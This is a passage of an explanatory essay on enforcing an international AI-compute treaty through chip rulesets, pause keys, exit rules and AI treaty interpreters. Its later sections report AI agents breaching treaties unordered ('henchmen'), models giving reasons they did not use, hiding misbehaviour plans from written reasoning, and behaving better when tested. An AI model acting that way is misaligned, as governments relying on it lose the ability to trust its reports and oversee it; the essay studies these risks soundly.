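A single state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre was twelve months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the data centre was ready. Of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau recorded notice periods, about 28% required four months or less.

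The reasoning makes sense for the state that wants to leave, but it considers only one of the two purposes of notice. Koremenos and Nau's results suggest that where cheating is tempting, the remaining states need more time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a training run four months after notice could match one that would have needed about 1.8 times as much computing power when notice was given. Finke acknowledges that the figure would change if data centres became quicker to build, or if signatories could detect an outsider's build-up in advance.

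A more serious problem with the five-year term is that better training methods may require the parties to lower the cap, while Finke discusses when to raise it. If methods keep improving at the same sixfold rate, a run at an unchanged cap would achieve after five years what once took almost 8,000 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds while the agreement is in force, and would require only a small number of states to consent so that they can act quickly.

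The fallback also favors the state most eager to resume training. If the agreement ends unless everyone consents to an extension, that state only has to refuse. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. This would help as long as the eager state isn't in the group, but in a treaty on AI, at least one of the United States and China would very likely insist on being in it.

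### Exits that other states dispute

Arms control treaties often allow a state to withdraw when "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and they generally let that state judge whether this has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. Russia disliked the decision but did not deny that the treaty allowed it.

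North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in dispute. The treaty requires three months' notice (Finke gives six). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the international nuclear inspectors. Many governments have never accepted the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as a member in breach of the treaty. At a treaty meeting that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself to avoid a decision on whether it was still a member.

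The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishments for cheating, though the temptation to cheat is strong. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave such terms out by design and rely on informal punishment. Leaving them out let other governments choose between sanctions and talks with North Korea, but it didn't prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Diplomats could leave North Korea's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty open for more than twenty years. A chip has to either run a computation or block it, so an agreement enforced by chips would need someone to decide, before the notice period ended, whether a withdrawal notice was valid.

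If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave only if all the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an early version of this rule in 1963, wanted to list the kinds of treaty that states could not leave, including disarmament treaties, but the drafters couldn't agree on the list. A cap on AI training looks much like disarmament, so a government that tried to leave a treaty imposing one would probably face strong objections if the treaty had no exit clause. North Korea faced objections in 1997, when it tried to leave a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it needed the consent of every other party, and three years later North Korea submitted an overdue report under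 the treaty.

The legal scholars Bradley and Gulati note that a state typically also has some right to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, even if the treaty has no exit clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

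Courts read these conditions narrowly. Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, arguing that communism had fallen, the project no longer made economic sense, and people knew more about the environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. It held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty's terms allowed the two countries to take account of it.

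Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to a cap on AI if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That seems doubtful, because Finke and others who write about such agreements already foresee this. The more carefully negotiators discuss a danger, the harder it is for their governments to claim later that they didn't foresee it. If negotiators want this to be a ground for leaving, they should write it into the treaty, even if no chip can detect it.

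A state that wins the legal argument for leaving the treaty may still be unable to lift the cap on its chips. If changing the ruleset requires both governments' signatures, its former partner can refuse to release the chips even after the state has lawfully left. A usable right to leave would have to be part of the ruleset, for example as a rule that unlocks both countries' chips on the same day, four months after a valid notice.

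## How can people change or halt rules that machines enforce?

An exit rule helps a state that wants to leave, but most problems arise while everyone is still in the agreement. The parties then need a way to amend the terms, and a faster way to stop a rule that is doing harm. Aarne and Petrie worked out how governments might amend a ruleset on AI chips. The best evidence on stopping machines quickly comes from blockchains and stock exchanges.

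### How a chip accepts a new rule

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each chip leaves the factory with the approvers' public keys inside it and accepts a new version of the ruleset only if every approver has signed it. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, which the chip measures with its own clock. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the old one. If they don't extend it, the chip locks or falls back on a more restrictive baseline.

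Without an expiry date, an owner who disliked a stricter version could choose not to install it. The approvers couldn't solve this by sending a stop signal because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. But blocking a message that the chip needs to keep running wouldn't help the owner.

If the lifetime is three months, a reluctant owner can delay an urgent correction by up to three months. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for data centres, especially those that keep their chips off the internet for security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests one-way links that let renewals in but no data out. Aarne and Petrie would set lifetimes of about a month at first, when bugs are most likely, and lengthen them later.

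Requiring every approver to sign makes it hard for one government to use the ruleset for its own political ends. Any new restriction must also satisfy the approver least worried about the risk. Adding approvers slows the process, so Aarne and Petrie expect a small group of major states to sign, with smaller states perhaps sharing a signature as a bloc.

*Technical Options* suggests requiring fewer signatures to change a number within an agreed range than to rewrite the whole system. If there are only two approvers, the smaller change would need one signature, so either government could move the compute cap within that range by itself. The two governments would probably agree only to a narrow range.

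### What happens if nobody signs

The fallback affects what a party can demand for its signature, even if the parties never use the fallback. Suppose a ruleset is about to expire, and state A wants an update that is worth 6 to A and nothing to state B. B will sign in return for a payment or concession. Assume the two states evenly split the gain from agreeing, measured against what each would get if the talks failed.

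If the old ruleset simply stays in force, agreement gains them 6, and A pays B 3. Now suppose the chips lock. A relies heavily on AI and would lose 40, while B would lose 10. Agreement now gains them 56, so each should end up 28 better off than under a lock. That requires A to pay 18, three times what the update is worth to it. In general, A pays

(*v* + *L*_A − *L*_B) / 2,

where *v* is the update's value to A, and *L*_A and *L*_B are what each state loses under the fallback.

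| If they fail to agree | A loses | B loses | A pays for B's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old ruleset continues | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chips revert to a baseline | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Chips lock | 40 | 10 | 18 |

A lock therefore gives leverage to the state that needs its chips least. If both states would lose 40, A would again pay only 3, though both would lose a lot if the talks failed.

A state that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips loses nothing when the ruleset expires. In the example, B could then charge 23 to sign, or it might refuse to sign at any price, because the lock would shut down A's chips and leave B's running. Aarne and Petrie consider this possibility particularly dangerous, which is one reason they let approvers extend an old version.

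### Who should be able to extend the old rules?

If one signature is enough for an extension, nobody can threaten a shutdown, which gives the advantage to whichever state prefers the existing rules. If researchers discovered that models well below the cap were dangerous, a state that profited from the cap could keep extending it and refuse to sign anything stricter.

A single signature also makes it easier to cheat. After all the approvers sign a stricter version, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centres. Chips that receive the extension cannot detect that a newer version exists. Inspectors could have chips prove which version they are running, but a government might claim that some chips were lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that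 numbers its signatures and never produces two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

A majority rule prevents one approver from letting the chips lock by refusing to sign, but only if there are at least three approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. With three, any two can keep the chips running without the third. Those two can also refuse to sign together and make demands of the third, although their own chips would lock too. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome such leverage if it forced a reluctant state to accept more safety or share the benefits of AI more fairly.

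One could even accept letting any major state veto AI development, since everyone has to live with the results. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, and chips that run finished models kept working under baseline rules.

### A baseline that keeps hospitals running

A baseline ruleset permits certain computations whatever the approvers do. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, because such a group couldn't contribute much to a large training run. It could also allow programs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a hospital's scan-reading system.

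In an earlier version of the design, Petrie and colleagues suggested letting owners return to the baseline whenever they liked, to protect them from increasingly intrusive updates. If a faulty update blocked hospital scanners, the hospitals could also revert that night without waiting for either government, as long as their software was already on the list.

Nobody can force an owner to update the baseline, so a loophole in it may be permanent. A model that looks safe when the authorities sign it may turn out to be dangerous years later. *Technical Options* adds that it is hard to choose how much the baseline should allow. If it is too generous, owners can ignore new rules, and if it is too strict, it differs little from a lock. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be technically very difficult to build into the first generation of chips.

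### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also consider a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, so chip owners would never have to fear a stricter rule later. It needs no expiry dates, because owners will gladly install a version that lets them do more. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might block all large computations on new chips, then permit particular kinds as evidence of their safety came in.

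A ratchet is wrong for a cap on training compute because the parties need to lower the cap as training methods improve. The ratchet would also prevent the parties from forcing owners to repair a flaw in the first version.

The parties could instead restrict what later updates may contain. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could apply a rule such as "no update may put a particular state at a disadvantage", because nobody can define it precisely enough. Simple limits are more practical. For instance, a chip could reject any update that changed the cap by more than half, or that removed an approver without that approver's signature. The signature requirement would be very important under majority voting, where two approvers could otherwise use an update to remove the third.

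Petrie and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which each party commits its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, can't take the commitment back, and renews it before it runs out. If two governments make one-year commitments and normally renew them with six months left, a government that doesn't renew gives the other six months' warning.

### Pause keys and emergency councils

None of these procedures is fast enough for an emergency. Blockchain programs often give somebody a pause key, which can stop a program but not rewrite it, or let a small council freeze suspicious accounts. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 cases of losses from hacks and other failures since 2016. In 601 of them an emergency control could in principle have helped, and in 130 somebody used one. They examined 52 interventions closely:

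| Who could intervene | Cases | Usual time to contain the damage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of fixed keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

(Success is roughly the share of the threatened money that people saved.)

The last row doesn't show that votes are good at stopping thefts. In the Cetus case, for instance, validators had already frozen the money, and the vote decided only whether to return it. There are only nine cases, so the councils' lead over key-holders could easily reflect the kinds of attack each faced. The times are more informative, since some attacks take place within a single transaction and even half an hour is too slow to stop them.

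Elem and Talmon compare emergency controls by adding up their expected costs:

standing cost + *p* × (*t* × *d* + *b*).

The standing cost is the harm, such as lost trust, that comes from somebody merely having the power. *p* is the chance of an attack, *t* is the time needed to stop it, *d* is the damage per minute, and *b* is the disruption from stopping the system.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $100,000 a minute. A single key-holder who can stop it in 30 minutes limits the loss to $3 million, and a council that takes 75 minutes limits it to $7.5 million. The faster response is worth 5% of the difference, or $225,000 a year. The council is still the better choice if users put the added cost of trusting one key-holder instead of a council above $225,000 a year. The standing cost of trusting either is very hard to measure, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge.

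Interventions against particular accounts or functions worked about as well as those that stopped a whole program or network, with average success rates of 43.5% and 40.4%, and they disrupted fewer bystanders. But they are easier to evade. In November 2025 the Sonic network froze an attacker's accounts within two hours, but the attacker still got 78.5% of the money out, having signed approvals that let a different account collect it.

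Some designers let pause keys expire so that users can eventually rely on code nobody can stop. In the same month, the exchange Balancer could not stop a thief from emptying its older pools because the power to pause them had expired. The team could still pause newer pools with the same flaw. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, and that emergency councils should need regular reappointment.

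### Limits and delays

A spending limit reduces losses even if nobody notices the attack. If a $100 million fund can pay out at most $2 million a day, a thief who finds a flaw on Friday evening can take about $6 million by Monday evening. But the same limit makes an honest investor wait ten days to withdraw $20 million. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar limit for AI chips, in which each licence allows a fixed number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it stops or slows down sharply until an outside authority grants more.

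A mandatory delay like Compound's lets users inspect a change before it takes effect, but it also slows repairs. A system can allow quick pauses while keeping changes slow, but the pause has to last longer than the delay. If changes take seven days and a pause ends after three, the faulty code starts running again before the repair takes effect.

### Do trading halts calm a market?

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since the crash of October 1987. Under the American thresholds in force since 2013, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the index falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. Trading in a single share also pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly.

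*Critical Market Crashes* explains that a trading halt gives brokers time to reach clients and collect the money those clients owe. But traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before they are locked in, which economists call the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced rules that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who hadn't sold by the end of the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed. Both thresholds were reached on the first day of trading. Three days later, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rules that evening.

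Studies disagree about the effects of China's separate daily price limits on individual shares. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports trading patterns that fit the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds the opposite, that trading calmed down as prices approached the limit, and describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

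In the United States, a 7% fall in prices halted trading on four days in March 2020, and prices didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of them. This is consistent with a calming effect, but prices might have stopped falling anyway. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that in 1987 some countries with strict halts, including France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses. Halts clearly give people time, but the evidence that they calm traders is weak.

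An AI agreement could also produce a magnet effect. If developers expect their chips to stop when a published danger measure reaches a certain level, they have a reason to start their largest training runs just before it does.

### Cancelling trades after the fact

Exchanges can also undo trades. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares sold for a penny. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% above or below those just before the collapse. A sale at 59% below the earlier price was not cancelled. Because the exchanges chose the cutoff afterwards, nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand. Regulators later approved more specific rules for cancelling trades, and exchanges now use price bands to block many such trades before they happen.

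In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange went further and cancelled a morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, after the price more than doubled in a few hours. It said many of its members might otherwise collapse. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for roughly $470 million in lost profits, but English courts held that the exchange had acted lawfully. Critics still thought it had rescued traders who had bet on lower prices at the expense of those who had bet on higher ones.

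Exchanges can cancel trades because they control the records and can act before the final payment. Nobody can cancel a finished training run this way, since the developer may already have copied the model. Stopping a computation before it finishes is therefore more important for AI chips.

### What should the chips do while people decide?

A system that "fails open" keeps running when it can't determine whether something is allowed, and one that "fails closed" stops. Most proposals for AI agreements lean towards failing closed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which operators switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and shut down the whole site as a last resort. Four of the eight proposals it compares include kill-switches.

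The most extreme version is a circuit that destroys the chip with a burning compound if it loses power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on protecting chips from tampering, lists this as one option. An attacker couldn't disable the safeguards by cutting the electricity, but a long power failure might destroy an honest owner's data centre. The memo also suggests batteries, which would make that less likely.

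Less drastic off-switches can also do damage. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip so that nobody can bypass them all, but acknowledges that a flaw in the circuits could block legitimate work. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything inside it, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against housing AI chips with important computers that do other work.

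Whether to stop a suspicious computation depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability of danger, *H* the harm from letting a dangerous computation run, and *F* the cost of stopping a harmless one, the chip should stop if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Developers regularly save copies of a model during a large training run so they can resume after a pause, and stopping a harmless run for a day does little harm beyond the delay. If a dangerous run would do 500 times as much harm as that pause, the chip should stop the run even if the chance of danger is only 1 in 500. People can then spend several days deciding whether to let it continue.

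Hospital scans can't wait long. Suppose stopping the chips for a day would do 40 units of harm if they are running scanners, and leaving them on would do at most 20 if someone is using them for forbidden training. The chips should then keep running while inspectors investigate, unless the probability of cheating is above two-thirds.

The ruleset should therefore have different defaults for different uses, but some uses have no good default. If a suspicious program is controlling a power grid, either stopping it or letting it run could be disastrous, so the grid's operators need a manual procedure they have practised and the authority to use it immediately.

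### Who should hold the keys?

Anyone who can stop a system can demand something in return for leaving it running. A key-holder can therefore exploit both parties, much as the aquarium could exploit its supplier. Spreading the power among several people reduces this danger but makes it harder to act quickly.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a key-holder can't be reached within an hour of an emergency, and a 5% chance that the same person would misuse the key in a given year. If the five members of a council are independent of one another, the number of signatures required makes a large difference:

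| Signatures needed to pause | Chance that the council can't act in time | Chance of a wrongful pause in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | Almost none |

A three-of-five rule looks by far the best here, but only because the members are independent. If three of them take orders from the same government, the council in effect has one key-holder.

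Votes that look democratic can be just as concentrated. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied organizations whose members vote on a blockchain and can delegate their votes. In the median organization, one delegate held 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of the 38 organizations they could check, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the minimum turnout. Madhwal and colleagues note that this doesn't prove any delegate had taken control.

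States have reason to fear letting a majority change the ruleset. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the other countries might pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, to make that country share its technology. If a change needs *k* votes out of *n*, a state can block it on its own only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. A major power will insist on having that many, and the vote then works much like one that requires unanimity. A state might accept fewer votes if it can't tell whether it will later be in the majority or the minority.

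A neutral body, like the one that *Toward a Global Regime* would put in charge of licences, has no AI project of its own to favour. But a powerful member could put pressure on it through its staff or its budget, and it would be an attractive target for spies. Its power is harder to abuse if it can only pause all the parties' chips at once, because it then can't sell an exemption or punish one party. If each pause also lapses after, say, ten days unless the approvers renew it, the body can't keep anyone's chips off for long to extract concessions.

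The parties can also choose whether running a chip or stopping it requires every government's agreement. If every government has to sign a licence before the chip can run, any of them can switch it off by refusing. If a licence from any one of them is enough, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, the chip switches off only if all of them refuse. The second arrangement protects owners well against abuse, but it would be little use in an emergency caused by a government that issues licences.

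### Programs that carry their own renegotiation

A machine can also take part in the renegotiation itself. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can read each other's code before they act. In their example, two people send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. The first number in each cell is what the first person gets:

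| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each person may send a program that accepts only their favorite slot, expecting the other person to give way. If both people do this, no meeting happens and both get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program checks whether the other has the same step and works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful, as it is here, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs carry out an outcome that appears on both. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions. The step can't leave anyone worse off.

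A tough bargainer might still worry that naming a compromise would lose them a better deal. To prevent this, each program's list can depend on the other program's code. The first program can list slot 3 if its opponent would otherwise accept only slot 2, and leave it off if the opponent would accept slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side loses by being this flexible. Each person is then sure of at least the worst payoff they could get from any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The programs can't guarantee more, because the two sides may still disagree over who gets the 3.

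The proof assumes that each program can read the other's code perfectly and that neither side expects punishment for being willing to renegotiate. Rival governments would find both assumptions hard to meet, although a published ruleset on mutually inspected chips would come closer to meeting them than most software.

Two governments could use a similar step when a ruleset is about to expire. Each would submit a list of caps it could accept for the next three months, and the chips would adopt one that appeared on both lists. If the lists had no cap in common, the chips would use the baseline. This could prevent a shutdown that neither government wanted.

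The same step would be harmful where an agreement relies on a wasteful threat, as the aquarium's locked option did. If programs automatically searched for a better outcome, the unadapted unit would be sold after all, and the supplier would have less reason to adapt it.

Programs can also choose only among outcomes that people have described to them. If the governments have listed caps but the real problem is a misclassified hospital scanner, finding a cap that appears on both lists won't fix it.

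## Can an AI interpreter supply the judgement that fixed code lacks?

An official who heard about the blocked hospital scanners could tell from the rule's purpose, without a list of caps, that the hospitals should carry on. Thompson notes that courts fill gaps in contracts in a similar way, by asking what the parties would have wanted if they had foreseen the situation. A language model can now read an agreement, its negotiating history and a description of a new case, and give a reasoned answer to that question. If its answers are good enough, automated enforcement can avoid the rigidity of fixed code.

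An AI interpreter would also let an agreement use some facts that the parties can observe but a chip can't verify. A model could verify them, at least roughly, by comparing inspectors' reports, hospital records and emails, much as a judge does. But governments can forge documents, and a model can't read what they never wrote down.

### Contracts that write their own terms

In *Self-Driving Contracts*, the legal scholars Casey and Niblett (2017) imagined agreements in which the parties settle only a broad goal. After they sign, software gathers information and turns the goal into specific instructions when performance is due. In the extreme case, the parties need to agree only on the outcome they want and how to share the gain. Some car insurers already adjust a driver's premium using data from an in-car device. Under a more advanced contract, software would show the driver how to reduce the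 risk during the trip, or work out what "reasonable efforts" require of a company this week.

Casey and Niblett think software can combine the predictability of a precise rule with the flexibility of a vague standard. The parties can check beforehand what it would order in any situation they can describe, and its orders won't favour one side afterwards unless somebody has programmed it that way. They compare this to a set of sealed envelopes, each marked with a situation and containing the answer. In that sense the contract is complete, even though most of the answers haven't been read. The parties therefore have less to renegotiate and fewer chances for hold-up.

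The envelopes are a good comparison for software that never changes, but a system that learns may answer the same question differently next year. Casey and Niblett reply that its answer is still predetermined if one counts what it has learned as part of the situation. That is true, but it doesn't help a supplier who must decide today whether to invest, because nobody can check today an answer that depends on next year's data.

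Self-driving contracts still need courts, because the software determines what a party has to do, but if that party refuses, the other must sue. A smart contract carries out the consequence automatically but applies only the terms that somebody wrote. Combining the two would give fully automated enforcement something like a judge's discretion. Casey and Niblett leave that combination to later research.

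### Asking the founders

In the most ambitious version, an AI would continue to interpret the agreement after everyone who signed it had died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that people could use artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of goals, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years or more.

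Human institutions drift because their founders die and later generations read the founding texts differently. An institution that runs on AI could keep exact copies of its interpreter in many places and compare them to detect damage. It could load the original whenever a new question came up and ask it for an answer. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

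Such an institution could change its means but not its ends, so it would handle the hospital scanners well but a mistaken goal badly. The Congress that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, also paid for segregated schools in Washington. An interpreter that preserved that Congress's views would probably have disagreed with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling that the amendment forbids segregated schools. Two governments that sign a ten-year agreement must also choose, on a smaller scale, whether to let their interpreter's views change, because an interpreter whose views can never change also keeps the misconceptions of the people who trained it.

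### Agents that put a treaty before their orders

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines in detail how machines might interpret an international agreement. It concerns AI agents that work for governments, for example in logistics, intelligence or military planning. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any that would breach a designated treaty. The idea extends a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that obey domestic law.

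The article mainly warns about AI agents that are loyal but lawless, which it calls henchmen. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper, or fear prosecution under the next government. A henchman has no such scruples or fears, and it might break a treaty without orders if it judges that its government would benefit. The government could then deny responsibility, and even an honest government would find it hard to prove that it had not ordered the breach. If instead both sides' agents refuse to breach the treaty, neither government has to rely on the other's officials. The agents could also keep promises that chips cannot enforce, such as a promise not to attack the other side's power grid.

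Before accepting a task or taking a step, the agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate the chance that its plan would breach the treaty and compare this with a limit on legal risk, which the treaty itself might set. If the limit were 5%, the agent would go ahead if it estimated a 2% chance of a breach, but at 20% it would refuse and look for another way to do the job.

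A full legal analysis of every action would use too much computing power. The article suggests that agents could rely on quick judgement for routine actions, as law-abiding people do, and save careful analysis for doubtful ones. They could also look up what other agents concluded in similar cases.

The agent would have no legal duties of its own. The treaty would be part of its specification, and the article argues that international law should treat the agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. Otherwise an agent might reason that the treaty doesn't apply to it, because treaties bind only states and it is neither a state nor a state's representative. The governments could prevent this by naming the agents in the treaty.

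### Reading a treaty by the Vienna rules

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties, how the parties have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still obscure, or the result is absurd, they may consult the negotiation records.

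Suppose a treaty bans unregistered "training", and a hospital group's scan-reading system adjusts itself slightly every night using that day's scans. This is training in the ordinary sense of the word. But according to the preamble, the parties want to prevent dangerous general-purpose models, and both governments have known about the practice for two years without objecting. An agent that applied the Vienna rules would probably let the system run, whereas a ruleset that identified training by its pattern of operations would block it.

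According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the convention does not explicitly limit interpretation to humans, though one could argue that "good faith" requires a state of mind that machines lack. The agent's reading would guide only its own conduct and bind no one else.

The article admits that agents would have trouble with the evidence. Records of negotiations are often scattered or closed to outsiders, and governments can plant false evidence of how states apply a treaty. In 2025, researchers found that a network of websites called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. Agents could consider only evidence from an authenticated archive. Two governments could set up such an archive fairly easily for a new treaty, but it would be much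 harder for an old treaty whose records are spread over many countries.

Considering other international law can also become endless, because thousands of treaties and judgments may be relevant. The article suggests drafting the treaty so that agents rarely need to look elsewhere, or having them consult one other body of law at a time and stop when they find an answer.

Governments may also not want neutral agents. A judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible reading that suits the government. According to the article, states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests altogether, so agents on opposite sides may follow the same text but behave differently. The article suggests that parties might tolerate minor differences. That seems optimistic for a cap on AI training, because each side would suspect that these differences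 were adding up to an advantage for the other.

### A tribunal for the agents

The Vienna Convention also lets parties agree on special meanings and, the article argues, on their own rules of interpretation. They could define a term such as "self-replication" exactly. They could also tell each agent to treat other agents' past decisions as the main evidence of how states apply the treaty. This would make the agents' readings converge and reduce the influence of planted articles, though a mistaken reading could spread in the same way.

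The parties could set up a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. It could decide cases after something had gone wrong and rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Agents would have a growing body of decisions to draw on, and people would keep the final authority over what the treaty means.

A tribunal may move away from what the governments intended. Members of the World Trade Organization reserved the formal power to interpret its rules for their own representatives, but over time its Appellate Body came to play a large part in interpreting them. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear appeals. If a tribunal for AI agents similarly stopped working, the agents could keep applying its old rulings, but nobody could correct those rulings.

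### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

AI systems can already write competent legal arguments. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an invented case in international law. Judges scored them from average to superior, with a few nearly perfect scores, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organization and clarity. Current models would very likely do better.

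It is harder to know whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis on customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as law. The models correctly described how to identify such a rule and gave plausible answers, but when Deeks and Hollis pressed them, they found that the models hadn't used that method. The models had searched the literature generally and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups, when they should have looked at what states had said and done.

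Training can make this worse. People who rate a model's answers tend to reward the ones they agree with, so an agent may learn to conclude that whatever its government wants is legal. When developers penalize a model for openly planning to misbehave, it may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. A model may also behave better when it recognises it is being tested.

The article considers whether governments need to understand an agent's reasoning at all. People trust human judges without being able to read their minds, as long as the judges decide similar cases alike and cannot be bribed. The governments could test an agent on many cases until both accepted its answers. But they have some reason to assume that a human judge understands the treaty's concepts roughly as its drafters did. A model's concepts might differ from the drafters' in a way that shows up only in unusual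 cases, which are the ones that parties need an interpreter for.

*Treaty-Following AI* concludes that agents are still too brittle for governments to adopt the plan directly. Much of its evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. But greater legal skill won't remove the doubts about their honesty, because a model that is better at legal argument can also make more convincing excuses.

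After every software update, each government would also have to check that the other was still using treaty-following agents. Inspectors could confirm that an approved model had not changed, and a third party's model could review a random sample of its legal decisions. Neither check would find other agents running in a secret data centre. A government could also divide a forbidden operation among many agents, each of which might judge its own part legal.

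### Code and plain English in CT-Bench

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether AI agents do better with contracts in code or in ordinary language. In its game, CT-Bench, two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent has red chips but no blue ones, and the other has the reverse, so on many boards at least one of them needs help. An agent that reaches the opposite corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The agents can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but they can break those promises.

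Before the first move, the agents could negotiate a binding contract about who would pay for which squares. In the coded version, a judge model turned their conversation into a list, both agents confirmed it, and a program made the payments. In the plain-English version there was no list. The judge reread the whole negotiation whenever an agent wanted to move, and decided whether the agreement covered that move. A third contract, also in code, let the agents share the points for finishing. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards:

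| Contract | Games in which both agents finished | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Payment for squares, in code | 79% | 89% |
| Payment for squares, in plain English | 57% | 75% |
| Shared points, in code | 62% | 78% |

The difference was larger on the boards where both agents needed help. Both finished in 79% of games with the coded contract for squares, 61% with no contract, and 46% with the plain-English contract.

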